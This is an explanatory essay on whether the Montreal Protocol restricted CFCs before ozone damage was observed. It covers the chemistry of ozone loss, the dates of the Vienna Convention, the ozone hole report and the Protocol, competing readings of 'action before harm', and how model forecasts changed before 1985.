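# Whether the Montreal Protocol acted before observed ozone harm

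## Ozone, CFCs and the order of events from 1974 to 1992

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty that limits the production and consumption of gases that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. Every member state of the United Nations has since ratified it, and many writers call it the most successful environmental treaty.

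The Montreal Protocol's reputation rests partly on the belief that governments restricted CFCs before the chemicals had done observable damage. Whether that belief is correct depends on a few dates, several of them only weeks apart. An earlier treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, came just before the first widely read report of the Antarctic ozone hole. The Protocol came more than two years after that report, but shortly before scientists announced the measurements that tied the hole to industrial chlorine.

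### The ozone layer and the gases that reach it

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms, O₃, whereas the oxygen that animals breathe has two. About nine tenths of it lies in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere between roughly 10 and 50 kilometres up. There, short-wave ultraviolet radiation from the sun splits ordinary oxygen molecules into single atoms, each of which can join another oxygen molecule to form ozone. Other reactions turn ozone back into ordinary oxygen. The amount of ozone depends on the balance between formation and loss, so an additional cause of loss reduces it.

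The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, ultraviolet radiation with wavelengths of about 280 to 315 nanometres that ordinary oxygen lets through. The UV-B that reaches the ground burns skin, can cause skin cancer and cataracts, and damages some crops. The ozone in city smog is the same molecule, but it is a pollutant with other causes, and the Protocol does not cover it.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists working for General Motors developed them around 1930 as refrigerants to replace ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers also used them in spray cans, air conditioners and plastic foams, and electronics factories used them as cleaning solvents. Halons are similar compounds that contain bromine. They put out fires without soaking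 or corroding equipment, which suited aircraft and computer rooms.

The same stability brings CFCs to the stratosphere intact. The lower atmosphere has two main ways of cleaning itself: rain washes out gases that dissolve in water, and a reactive fragment called the hydroxyl radical attacks gases that contain hydrogen. CFCs hardly dissolve, and they have no hydrogen. So they spread through the whole lower atmosphere, and the slow overturning of the air lifts them until they are above much of the ozone layer. There they meet ultraviolet radiation of a wavelength too short to reach the ground, and it breaks them. For CFC-12, a common refrigerant, the reaction is:

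CF₂Cl₂ + ultraviolet light → CF₂Cl + Cl

The free chlorine atom on the right destroys ozone. CFCs break down slowly. A molecule of CFC-12 survives for about a century on average, and one of CFC-11, a common foaming agent, for about half as long. Emissions therefore accumulate, and a cut in production lowers stratospheric levels only after a delay. The World Meteorological Organization's release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* dates the peak of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica to around 2000, about thirteen years after the Protocol was signed.

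### How one chlorine atom destroys many ozone molecules

Even at their peak, chlorine compounds made up less than four parts per billion of the air, while ozone in the middle stratosphere reaches several parts per million. If each chlorine atom destroyed one ozone molecule, nobody would have needed a treaty. The danger comes from a catalytic cycle, a set of reactions that hands the chlorine back at the end:

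Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net result: O₃ + O → 2 O₂

In the first step, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide loses its oxygen to a free oxygen atom. The two steps remove an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom that could have formed another, and they leave the chlorine atom free to begin again. The cycle repeats until the chlorine reacts with something else and forms a harmless "reservoir" compound, chiefly hydrogen chloride (HCl) or chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which can later release it. Eventually the chlorine sinks into the lower atmosphere and rain removes it. By then, one atom may have destroyed about 100,000 ozone molecules. Bromine from halons goes through similar cycles and is roughly sixty times as destructive per atom, partly because its reservoir compounds break down so easily.

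The two-step cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful only in the upper stratosphere, at around 40 kilometres. This is where chemists in the 1970s looked for trouble. The ozone hole forms lower down, mostly between about 12 and 20 kilometres, where free oxygen atoms are scarce, and the two-step cycle cannot account for it. Chemists worked out the missing chemistry only after they knew of the hole. In the dark Antarctic winter, clouds form in the stratosphere, and on the surface of their particles the two reservoirs react with each other:

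HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms. These react with ozone as before, but the chlorine monoxide now builds up until its molecules form pairs. Sunlight then breaks the pairs into chlorine atoms and ordinary oxygen. This cycle turns two ozone molecules into three oxygen molecules without using free oxygen atoms. Over a few weeks, it can remove nearly all the ozone at some heights.

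Weather strongly affects the size of the ozone hole. The polar vortex, a ring of strong winds around Antarctica, traps the cold air that the clouds need, and its strength varies from year to year. WMO (2026), in its yearly ozone bulletin, ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and the atmosphere, which reported an unusually powerful vortex. The amount of chlorine over Antarctica had hardly changed between the two seasons. The size of the hole in any one year is therefore poor evidence about chlorine, and the influence of weather also made it hard to determine in the 1980s what had caused the hole. Winds alone remained a serious alternative explanation until aircraft carried instruments into the vortex.

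### The Dobson unit

Scientists usually report ozone as a total column, meaning all the ozone above a point on the ground. They measure it in Dobson units, named after Gordon Dobson, the Oxford physicist who built the standard instrument for it in the 1920s. According to Younger of NASA's Earth Science News Team, 100 Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. One unit is about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ molecules above each square centimetre. The world average is around 300 units, equivalent to a layer about three millimetres thick.

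The ozone hole is the region where the ozone column falls below 220 units, the threshold that NASA's *2026 Antarctic OMPS and MERRA-2 Ozone* uses to calculate the missing mass of ozone. Scientists chose 220 because no measurement over Antarctica before 1979 had been lower. At the South Pole in 2026, NOAA measured a minimum of 105 units on 17 October, about a third of the world average.

A column total also does not show the height of the ozone. A loss near 40 kilometres, where the air is thin, reduces the total much less than an equal percentage loss near 20 kilometres. Chlorine could therefore deplete ozone in the upper stratosphere, as the theory of the 1970s predicted, and barely change the column total, which was the measurement ground stations had recorded for longest.

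### A convention and a protocol

The two ozone treaties are different kinds of instrument, and much confusion about the dates comes from treating them as one. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is a framework convention. Its parties accept a general duty to take appropriate measures against activities that are likely to harm the ozone layer, and agree to cooperate in research, exchange information and meet regularly. The Convention also sets out how they may adopt protocols later. It does not limit any substance, so a government could ratify it and go on making as many CFCs as before.

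The Montreal Protocol is a separate treaty under that framework, open only to parties to the Convention. Its control measures are binding limits, with dates, on named substances. In 1987 it covered eight substances, five CFCs and three halons. The limits apply to production and to consumption, which the Protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports. Each substance is weighted by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the ozone loss from a kilogram of it relative to the loss from a kilogram of CFC-11. A country can therefore cut one gas more deeply than another in the same group, as long as the weighted total stays under the limit.

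The parties can also change the Protocol in two ways. An adjustment tightens the limits on substances already listed, and it binds every party without new ratification, including any that voted against it. An amendment can add substances or institutions, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties used both at London in 1990 and at Copenhagen in 1992.

### The dates

The table has one line for each event. It dates scientific papers by publication, and treaties and amendments by adoption. The Protocol's entry into force has a separate line.

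| Date | Kind | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June 1974 | Science | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argue in *Nature* that chlorine from CFCs will destroy stratospheric ozone |
| 1978 | National law | The United States bans CFC propellants in most spray cans |
| 22 March 1985 | Treaty | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, without limits on any substance |
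| 16 May 1985 | Science | Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey report in *Nature* a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica |
| December 1986 | Treaty | Governments open negotiations on a protocol, in Geneva |
| 16 September 1987 | Treaty | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol and the first of them sign it |
| 30 September 1987 | Science | Scientists announce results from aircraft flights into the ozone hole, which tie it to chlorine |
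| 15 March 1988 | Science | The Ozone Trends Panel, an international review under NASA's lead, reports losses over the northern hemisphere too |
| 1 January 1989 | Treaty | The Montreal Protocol enters into force |
| 29 June 1990 | Treaty | The parties agree in London to end CFC production, in developed countries by 2000 |
| 25 November 1992 | Treaty | The parties agree in Copenhagen to bring that date forward to 1996 |

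The Vienna Convention came 55 days before the discovery of the ozone hole was published, though popular accounts often reverse the order and present the Convention as a response to the discovery. The mistake is easy to make because both events fall in the spring of 1985 and British instruments had recorded the low ozone values in earlier years. But those measurements had not yet been published, and the diplomats in Vienna had no widely known report of a hole to respond to.

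Governments adopted the Protocol, by contrast, exactly 28 months after the British paper appeared, not 18 months as is sometimes stated. Everyone negotiating in Montreal knew that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing each spring. Research aircraft were still flying from Punta Arenas, in southern Chile, on the day of the signing, and the scientists did not announce their results publicly until 30 September, two weeks later.

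Governments were not yet bound to make any cuts when they signed the Protocol. The Vienna Convention, on which the Protocol depended, entered into force only on 22 September 1988, a year after the signing, and the first CFC limits applied from July 1989. By then the aircraft results and the findings of the Ozone Trends Panel were public. The Convention was adopted before the ozone hole was reported, the Protocol was signed between that report and the evidence of the hole's cause, and the first binding limit came after both, so the answer to whether the world acted first depends on which event is counted as action. The American spray-can ban came before all three, but it was the act of one government and covered one use.

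### The ozone layer today

If current policies stay in place, ozone is projected to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment; the full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that recovery is slowing because the Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research showing that emissions of these raw materials, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's full recovery by up to ten years, toward the 2070s.

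## What "action before harm" claims

The best-known advocate of the claim is Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation in the negotiations and later wrote a history of them, *Ozone Diplomacy*. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005), he said that the treaty was "not a response to harmful developments or events" but "preventive action on a global scale". In his view, governments had accepted large, immediate costs to guard against dangers that theory predicted but nobody had yet proved.

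Benedick supported this by listing what scientists had not found by the time of the negotiations. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Computer models at the time predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. Nobody had detected an increase in UV-B at the ground, and the measurements that existed showed a decrease. He also described the ozone hole as an anomaly that most scientists thought might have natural causes.

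Six years later, Benedick (2011), in *Considerations on Governance for Climate Remediation Technologies*, wrote that a "totally unexpected seasonal collapse" of Antarctic ozone had come to light in the early 1980s. So he accepted that scientists had observed a severe loss before the treaty. His two statements are compatible if ozone loss over an almost uninhabited continent does not count as harm, or if it counts but did not prompt the treaty. He probably meant the first, since he added that such a collapse over populated areas would have been devastating for people, animals and plants.

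Mostafa Tolba, who headed the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), made the claim before the Protocol existed, when he opened the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention on 18 March 1985. In *Facing a Distant Threat*, Tolba (1985) told the delegates that depletion of the ozone layer "is not yet upon us". He said governments had made earlier environmental treaties only after species had disappeared or pollution had threatened to spoil coastal waters for fishing and bathing. This time, he said, they could deal with a threat before it became a problem, which he called the "anticipatory" response. The British paper on the ozone hole was published two months later.

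UNEP repeated the point in a 1989 booklet, which its *Vienna Convention at 40* reprints in part. According to the booklet, governments had never before agreed, even in principle, to deal with a worldwide environmental problem that nobody had yet felt and, "more importantly perhaps", that scientists had not yet proved. Acting before anyone feels a problem is different from acting before scientists prove it, because people can feel the effects of something long before anyone proves its cause, as they did with most infectious diseases.

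IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) makes a similar claim for the Protocol itself, classing it as proactive rather than reactive precaution. It defines proactive precaution as stopping a questionable activity, and giving up its benefits, to avoid consequences that may be irreversible, and reactive precaution as limiting damage that would otherwise get worse. But a government may also restrict an activity after damage has appeared and before anyone knows whether the activity caused it, and that case does not clearly fit either definition.

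### The popular account

In the version most people have heard, scientists found a hole in the ozone layer and governments then acted. For example, the HISTORY.com Editors (2020) write in *Discovery of Ozone Hole announced* that nations signed the Montreal Protocol "in direct response to the Nature article and corroborating studies", meaning the British paper of May 1985 and the work that followed it.

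Some versions get the order of events wrong. *Today is World Ozone Day* (2026), from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado Boulder, says that an American expedition's discovery, which helped to explain the ozone hole, led directly to both the Vienna Convention and the Protocol. The expedition went to Antarctica in 1986, so it cannot have led to the Convention, which was adopted on 22 March 1985 according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985). Burgess (2015), in *Benchmarks*, gets the dates right but still tells the popular story that international efforts to regulate CFCs gained little traction until the discovery, after which world leaders "sprang into action".

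Benedick and the HISTORY.com Editors mostly answer different questions, though they seem to contradict each other. Benedick lists measurements to show what governments didn't know when they signed, while the HISTORY.com Editors explain why governments signed when they did. Both accounts can be correct, because an alarming observation can hurry a government into action while the cause of what was observed is still unknown.

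Benedick's account and the popular one do conflict over motive. Benedick said that the treaty was not a response to harmful events, but in the popular account it was a response to the ozone hole. Gazeta's *Jonathan Shanklin, o cientista que descobriu o buraco na camada de ozônio*, a BBC interview with one of the hole's three British discoverers, says in its introduction that chemists had warned of the danger in the 1970s, but that the discovery of the hole spurred governments to act. Benedick's list cannot settle the disagreement, because a government can respond to an event that its scientists do not yet understand.

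### Four theses

"Action before harm" can mean at least four things:

1. Timing: governments adopted controls before anyone had observed any damage.
2. Attribution: governments adopted controls before scientists had established the cause of the damage they had observed.
3. Motive: theory moved governments to adopt controls, and observed damage did not.
4. Sufficiency: the controls that governments adopted before anyone observed damage were enough to prevent it.

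"Controls" here means binding limits on making or using CFCs and halons, which excludes the Vienna Convention but includes national laws. Governments counted national laws too. The preamble of a July 1987 draft protocol (UNEP, 1987) notes the "precautionary measures" that countries had already taken at national and regional level. Anyone who asserts the timing thesis therefore has to name the controls, because it could be true of the American spray-can ban of 1978 but false of the Protocol.

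The word "observed" matters as much, because damage can occur long before anyone sees it. The Brighter Side of News' *Ozone depletion actually began decades before holes in the ozone layer* reports on a study by Jian Guan of MIT and colleagues, who used a climate model to simulate the atmosphere from 1950 to 2014. They found that scientists with today's instruments and methods could first have detected human-caused ozone loss in 1957, high above the tropics. The main cause was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent. This was 17 years before Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs. The timing thesis would be false of every control in this history if it were about damage that had occurred, but it remains open as a thesis about observed damage because nobody in 1957 could see the loss.

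"Damage" could mean thinner ozone, more ultraviolet radiation at the ground, or disease. The choice of meaning can change whether each thesis is true, except perhaps the one about motive.

The timing thesis is also stronger than the attribution thesis. If governments adopted a control before anyone had observed the damage, they adopted it before anyone had established the cause, because nobody can establish the cause of damage that nobody has observed. But showing that governments acted before the cause was known does not show that they acted before the damage was observed.

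### A factory and a river

Suppose a factory discharges a chemical into a river. In January, a chemist calculates that the chemical will poison the fish once enough has built up. The first dead fish appears in June. In September, a laboratory shows that the chemical killed it. At some point in the year, the town council orders the factory to halve its discharge, which is not enough to save the fish. The table shows whether each of the four theses holds, depending on when and why the council acts.

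| What the council does | Timing | Attribution | Motive | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts in March because of the chemist's calculation | True | True | True | False |
| Acts in March because the factory has a cheaper chemical ready | True | True | False | False |
| Acts in July because of the calculation, and blames warm water for the dead fish | False | True | True | No earlier controls to test |
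| Acts in July because of the dead fish | False | True | False | No earlier controls to test |
| Acts in October because of the laboratory's result | False | False | False | No earlier controls to test |

If the council acts in July because of the dead fish, one resident can truthfully say that it acted before anyone knew what was killing them, and another that it acted only after they had started dying. Benedick makes the first kind of claim about the Montreal Protocol, and the HISTORY.com Editors make the second.

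The case of the council that blames warm water is easier to overlook. It acts after the first death but not because of it, so the order of events alone would wrongly suggest that the death prompted the action. In the case of the cheaper chemical, the opposite mistake would be to credit the council with foresight because it acts in good time, when it has other reasons for acting.

### Evidence that would decide each thesis

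The claim that action came before harm compares the date when governments adopted a particular control with the date when scientists first observed a particular kind of damage. The first date can be found in statutes and treaty texts, and the second in station records and scientific journals. The second date is ambiguous because an instrument records a low value, scientists later decide that the value is real, and a journal publishes it later still. Governments can respond only to information they have received, so it is fairer to judge them from the date of publication, or of an earlier private briefing.

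Ozone measurements alone could not show that chlorine was causing the loss. Scientists also had to measure chlorine compounds in the same air while the ozone was disappearing, and rule out winds as the main cause. The date by which they had done this depends on the standard of proof. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, a 1992 legal commentary, points to the strong correlations between chlorine monoxide and ozone loss that studies found in the autumn of 1987. Benedick, in a 2001 address to the American Physical Society, dated the "smoking gun" to March 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel reported.

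The claim about motive is the hardest to test, because it depends on what governments would have done if nobody had found the hole. The best evidence is a record of what each government wanted before the British paper appeared in May 1985, and of why its position changed afterwards. A UNEP working group kept such a record during the talks on the Vienna Convention. Sweden's expert, speaking for the Nordic countries, argued for reducing emissions. He conceded that the science was uncertain and that the predicted percentage of ozone loss kept changing, but said scientists generally agreed that their calculations pointed to a loss. The United States had already gone further. Benedick told the Senate that the Clean Air Act of 1977 allowed regulation of any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health.

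Both cases show governments taking theory seriously before there was an ozone hole to react to. They are not evidence about the governments that resisted controls in 1985 and accepted them in 1987. To study those governments, a historian would need their instructions to delegations, cabinet papers, and the recollections of people who were there, preferably people with no stake in the treaty's reputation.

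The Protocol's wording is weaker evidence of action before harm than it looks. In the preamble, as published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1990), the parties say that they are taking "precautionary measures" against emissions "likely to result in adverse effects", and they do not mention Antarctica. This would be equally consistent with a treaty based on theory and with negotiators who disagreed about what the ozone hole meant and chose words that everyone could sign.

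There is good evidence, at least in the United States, against the part of the popular account in which a frightened public forced governments to act. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* cites an American poll from the winter after the signing in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, with fewer than half of respondents seriously concerned. It also cites the official UN history of the issue, which found very few news stories about ozone in the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union between 1977 and 1985. Officials may still have been influenced by the hole, since they had their own scientific advisers. The count of news stories also ends in the year the British paper was published, so it cannot show the paper's effect.

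The same Dialogue Earth article argues that the prospect of substitutes made regulation politically possible, which is a different motive from theory or observed damage. In 1980 DuPont, then the world's largest producer of CFCs, patented a process for making a leading substitute. If the prospect of substitutes was the deciding motive, the motive thesis is false even if the hole had no effect. Company records and patent dates would help test this, but companies also look for substitutes because they expect regulation, so the order in which the two appeared does not prove which caused the other.

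Whether the controls were sufficient is mainly a question for atmospheric chemists. They would calculate how much chlorine would have reached the stratosphere under the controls in place before the first observed damage, and compare that with the level at which damage begins. For the ozone hole, Benedick put that level at about two parts per billion. Which controls to test depends on what counts as damage. If the Antarctic loss counts, the test covers only national measures and other steps taken before 1985. The 1987 limits can also be tested if only losses over populated latitudes count, using projections of chlorine under full compliance. Talbot reports a set of these projections, running to 2100, from Robert Watson of NASA's 1989 Senate testimony.

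Because CFCs last so long, a limit that would have been strict enough in 1970 could be too late by 1980. Tolba warned delegates in Vienna that it was "by no means certain" that they had not already "laid the trap of a serious depletion".

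## What theory predicted before the ozone hole was found

By the time Tolba warned the delegates in Vienna of a possible trap, scientists had spent eleven years calculating how much ozone CFCs would destroy. They broadly agreed that ozone would decline slowly worldwide over many decades, with the largest percentage loss at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. Nobody forecast a sudden collapse over Antarctica. Scientists disagreed about how much ozone would be lost, and their estimates rose and fell several times between 1974 and 1985.

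### The argument of 1974

Molina and Rowland wanted to know what happens to CFCs after people release them. Other researchers had already found CFC-12 at about 100 parts per trillion and CFC-11 at about 60 throughout the lower atmosphere. These amounts roughly matched all that industry had produced, so very little of either gas had disappeared.

The two chemists then looked for anything near the ground that might remove the gases. They ruled out rain and the hydroxyl radical. They also ruled out sunlight, because CFCs do not absorb the wavelengths that get through the ozone layer. A few measurements suggested that the ocean surface was in balance with the air above it and was not taking up much. They had almost no data on living organisms but judged rapid removal unlikely. The other steps in this part of the argument relied on measurements in the air or in the laboratory.

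The stratosphere was the remaining place where the gases might break up. Molina and Rowland measured how strongly the two gases absorb ultraviolet light at wavelengths from 200 to 227 nanometres, extending earlier laboratory data. CFCs absorb wavelengths between those that oxygen blocks and those that ozone blocks, so the light that breaks CFCs up reaches some way into the stratosphere. The laboratory work therefore showed that the gases would break up there.

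They used a one-dimensional model to estimate how quickly CFCs break up. It treated the whole atmosphere as a single column of air and replaced the winds with a rate of vertical mixing. Nobody knew the mixing rates well, and the strength of the ultraviolet light at 30 kilometres was uncertain by a factor of two or three. The model gave CFC lifetimes of 40 to 150 years, with most of the breakup at heights of 25 to 35 kilometres. If industry kept releasing CFCs at the same rate, their concentrations would eventually reach 10 to 30 times the level of the early 1970s.

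Laboratory measurements had established the speed of both steps in the cycle by which chlorine destroys ozone. Chemists also knew of a similar cycle, involving nitrogen oxides, that limits the natural amount of ozone. The slow step of the chlorine cycle ran six times as fast as the corresponding nitrogen reaction. Chemists were less sure how long a chlorine atom would stay active. It leaves the cycle when it takes a hydrogen atom from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, and it returns when a hydroxyl radical removes the hydrogen. They had at best a rough idea of how much hydroxyl the stratosphere contains, and this uncertainty caused most of the later changes in the forecasts.

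Molina and Rowland calculated that if emissions stayed at the 1972 rate of about 0.8 million tonnes a year, the stratosphere would eventually receive about 50 million chlorine atoms a second above each square centimetre of the Earth's surface. The natural supply of nitric oxide was of the same order. Other scientists had estimated that high-flying aircraft, by releasing an equal number of nitric oxide molecules, would destroy 6% of all ozone. The Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) attributes to the two chemists a forecast of 20% to 30%, but their paper doesn't predict a percentage loss.

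They warned that any ozone loss would keep growing for some time after it appeared, and that recovery could take as long as the gases survive. They also noted that their calculations covered only reactions between gases. Almost nobody had studied how chlorine behaves on the surface of particles in the stratosphere.

### Four estimates in eight years

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, published four estimates of the damage CFCs would do to the ozone layer. Each assumed that the world would keep releasing CFC-11 and CFC-12 at the rate of a recent year. Each gave the damage at steady state, when chlorine leaves the stratosphere as fast as it arrives, which would take a century or more to reach because CFCs last so long.

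| Academy report | Emissions assumed to continue | Eventual loss of total ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1973 rate | about 7.5% |
| 1979 | 1977 rate | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 1977 rate | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 1980 rate | 2% to 4% |

According to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, the 1976 report confirmed Molina and Rowland's hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that the 1979 panel expected half of the projected 16.5% ozone loss within thirty years, but that a British government study had concluded that scientists understood ozone depletion too poorly for such estimates to mean much. The next two Academy reports gave the British view some support, since the first cut the estimate by more than half and the second cut it by about half again.

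World emissions changed far less between 1973 and 1980 than the estimates did, so the choice of emissions year cannot explain the swings. Modellers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California recalculated the effect of 1974 emissions almost every year using the latest chemistry, as Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues describe in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*. Their estimate of the eventual ozone loss was 14% in 1975, 7% in 1977, 19% in 1979, 5% in 1981, 4% in 1984 and 7% in 1985.

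Estimates of ozone loss changed mainly because chemists revised the rates of reactions involving hydroxyl. Hydroxyl releases chlorine from hydrogen chloride. It also converts nitrogen dioxide to nitric acid, which leaves less nitrogen dioxide to bind chlorine monoxide, so more hydroxyl means more active chlorine. In 1977 laboratory chemists found that a reaction that produces hydroxyl was much faster than they had thought, and the estimates more than doubled. Around 1980 they found that reactions that remove hydroxyl were also faster, and the estimates fell.

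The Livermore group also forecast how a large fleet of stratospheric aircraft, whose exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, would affect ozone. In 1974 it forecast a 10% loss, in 1978 a 4% gain, and in 1981 a 7% loss. From 1977, the aircraft forecast tended to improve whenever the CFC forecast worsened, because extra hydroxyl leaves more chlorine but less nitrogen oxide available to destroy ozone. Measuring hydroxyl at 20 to 30 kilometres would have resolved much of the uncertainty, but as Johnston and colleagues noted, scientists still needed such a measurement in 1985.

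The Academy's figures in the table are for CFCs alone. Other gases were also increasing, and modellers began to include them in the early 1980s. Methane turns active chlorine into hydrogen chloride. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Nitrous oxide is a source of nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone but also tie up chlorine. In some one-dimensional calculations, these gases together cancelled the loss from CFCs or even produced a small net gain in ozone.

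The chemical industry used such results in a paper submitted to UNEP in 1981. It cited calculations in which the combined effects of CFCs, carbon dioxide and jet aircraft did not change ozone significantly until after 2000. But the global total can stay steady while ozone increases in the tropics and decreases farther north and south, where most of the people worried about skin cancer lived.

### *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*

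In May 1985 UNEP's Governing Council set a timetable for a protocol on CFCs, and the governments that would negotiate it needed an agreed account of the science. They received one in 1986, the three-volume *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. About 150 scientists from eleven countries contributed, and NASA coordinated the work for seven sponsors, including UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization and the European Commission. Cox, Wofsy and colleagues wrote in *Introduction and Science Summary* that the purpose was to give governments the best available information on whether human activities seriously threatened the ozone layer.

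One-dimensional models predicted an eventual loss of about 5% to 8% of total ozone if CFC emissions stayed at the 1980 rate and nothing else changed. Newer two-dimensional models, which distinguish latitudes and seasons as well as heights, predicted a loss of about 9% overall, with about 4% in the tropics, 9% in temperate regions and 14% near the poles. Every model predicted a loss of 60% to 80% near 40 kilometres. Modellers expected the polar regions to lose the most ozone because in winter ozone-poor air sinks from around that height at high latitudes.

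The forecasts depended heavily on how fast CFC emissions grew. With methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide also rising, CFC emissions had a relatively small effect on total ozone if they stayed constant or grew by 1.5% a year. If they grew by 3% a year, the ozone loss reached 10% after 70 years and was still increasing rapidly. These calculations would have given negotiators a stronger case for stopping the growth of CFC emissions than for eliminating them.

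Johnston and colleagues acknowledged the uncertainty, writing that nobody should be unduly surprised if a 7% ozone loss calculated in 1985 became 4% or 12% by 1988. They also reported an experiment by Richard Stolarski and Anne Douglass, who ran a NASA model 329 times with reaction rates chosen at random from within their ranges of error. For constant emissions at the current rate, the average loss was about 6%, and the range within one standard deviation was from almost nothing to more than 11%. When Stolarski and Douglass kept only the 125 runs that agreed with measurements of nitrogen oxides and chlorine monoxide at 25 kilometres, the average loss was 3%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points.

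The method dealt with errors in the known reaction rates. But every run used essentially the same list of reactions, so screening the runs could not reveal a missing reaction. Johnston and colleagues wrote that a model might omit reactions for lack of data or "because no one has thought of them yet", and that nobody could quantify this kind of uncertainty.

The British paper appeared when the scientists had almost finished drafting the negotiators' scientific assessment. Johnston and colleagues gave it a single paragraph, noting its report that total ozone over Antarctica fell by 5% to 30%, depending on the season, between 1957–73 and 1980–84. One of their two-dimensional models gave a loss of 2% to 3% there. They called it premature to do more than note the paper "with great interest" and recommend that others study it closely. The best available forecast for Antarctica was therefore too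 low by a factor of about ten in the worst season, and the assessment mentioned this only in passing.

### The missing reaction

In the same chapter, Johnston and colleagues listed chemistry that the modellers had left out, including the reaction that later explained the hole, in which hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate form chlorine gas and nitric acid. Laboratory chemists had found this reaction very slow when the gases mixed away from any surface, but fast on the surfaces of their apparatus. The panel thought it might also occur on the sulphuric acid droplets found throughout the stratosphere. Nobody had measured how fast it would go there, so the modellers could not include it.

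Without that reaction, almost all the chlorine in the lower stratosphere stays in its two inactive forms. One of the Livermore calculations that left the reaction out assumed 15 parts per billion of chlorine, about five times the level of the mid-1980s, together with twice as much methane and a fifth more nitrous oxide. In the model, ozone fell by 69% at 40 kilometres and by 11% at 30 kilometres. But at 20 kilometres, about the height where Antarctic ozone was already disappearing, it rose by about 4% on a global average. This happened partly because the thinner ozone above let more ultraviolet light through, which split oxygen lower down and created new ozone.

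The most important surfaces were those of polar stratospheric clouds. The stratosphere is so dry that these clouds form only below about −78 °C, when nitric acid and water freeze out of the air. Scientists knew of the clouds but had not connected them with ozone loss until June 1986, when Susan Solomon of NOAA did so in *Nature* with Rolando Garcia, Rowland and Donald Wuebbles. Solomon and Wuebbles had been on the panel that drafted the chapter on model predictions.

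The clouds free chlorine during the dark winter. The nitric acid from the same reaction stays in the cloud particles, and the larger particles sink, carrying nitrogen out of the ozone layer. When the sun returns, little nitrogen dioxide is left to turn chlorine monoxide back into chlorine nitrate, so the chlorine remains active and destroys ozone for weeks. The loss stops when the polar vortex breaks up in late spring and air rich in ozone and nitrogen dioxide flows in from the north. Aircraft measurements in 1987 confirmed the main points of this account.

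The clouds are also why the hole formed over Antarctica, which has the coldest and most stable winter vortex. The Arctic is usually warmer, and its vortex breaks up sooner. The cycle that destroys most of the ozone in the hole also differs from the one in the 1974 paper. Mario and Luisa Molina published it in 1987.

The models also gave little reason to expect an abrupt change at the chlorine levels of the 1980s. Benedick told the Senate that chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion before anyone could see an effect on ozone. Modellers knew that ozone loss could accelerate, because in their one-dimensional models it steepened once chlorine exceeded the nitrogen compounds that limit its effect. They expected this only at several times the 1985 chlorine level. The polar clouds created a similar condition much sooner by removing the nitrogen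 compounds.

The omission also affected how scientists read their measurements. Rowland (1991), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, explained that models that included only gas reactions led analysts to expect similar losses in every season. When they searched ground station records for a trend, they therefore gave most weight to summer, when ozone varies least from year to year and a small change is easiest to detect. This was sensible if the models were right, but the losses over the northern temperate zone turned out to be greatest in winter, and the earlier analyses had missed the difference.

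### Right about the cause, wrong about the damage

There is good reason to say the hole vindicated the theory. Eleven years before anyone reported it, Molina and Rowland had identified the gases, the element in them that destroys ozone, and why the damage would outlast the emissions. They also correctly predicted that CFCs would accumulate. Cox and colleagues reported concentrations for late 1985 of about 230 parts per trillion for CFC-11 and 400 for CFC-12, both roughly four times the figures in the 1974 paper. The theory also helped scientists look for a cause. The British team put chlorine in the title of its paper although it had not measured any over Antarctica, and without the earlier work it would have had no particular reason to suspect an industrial gas.

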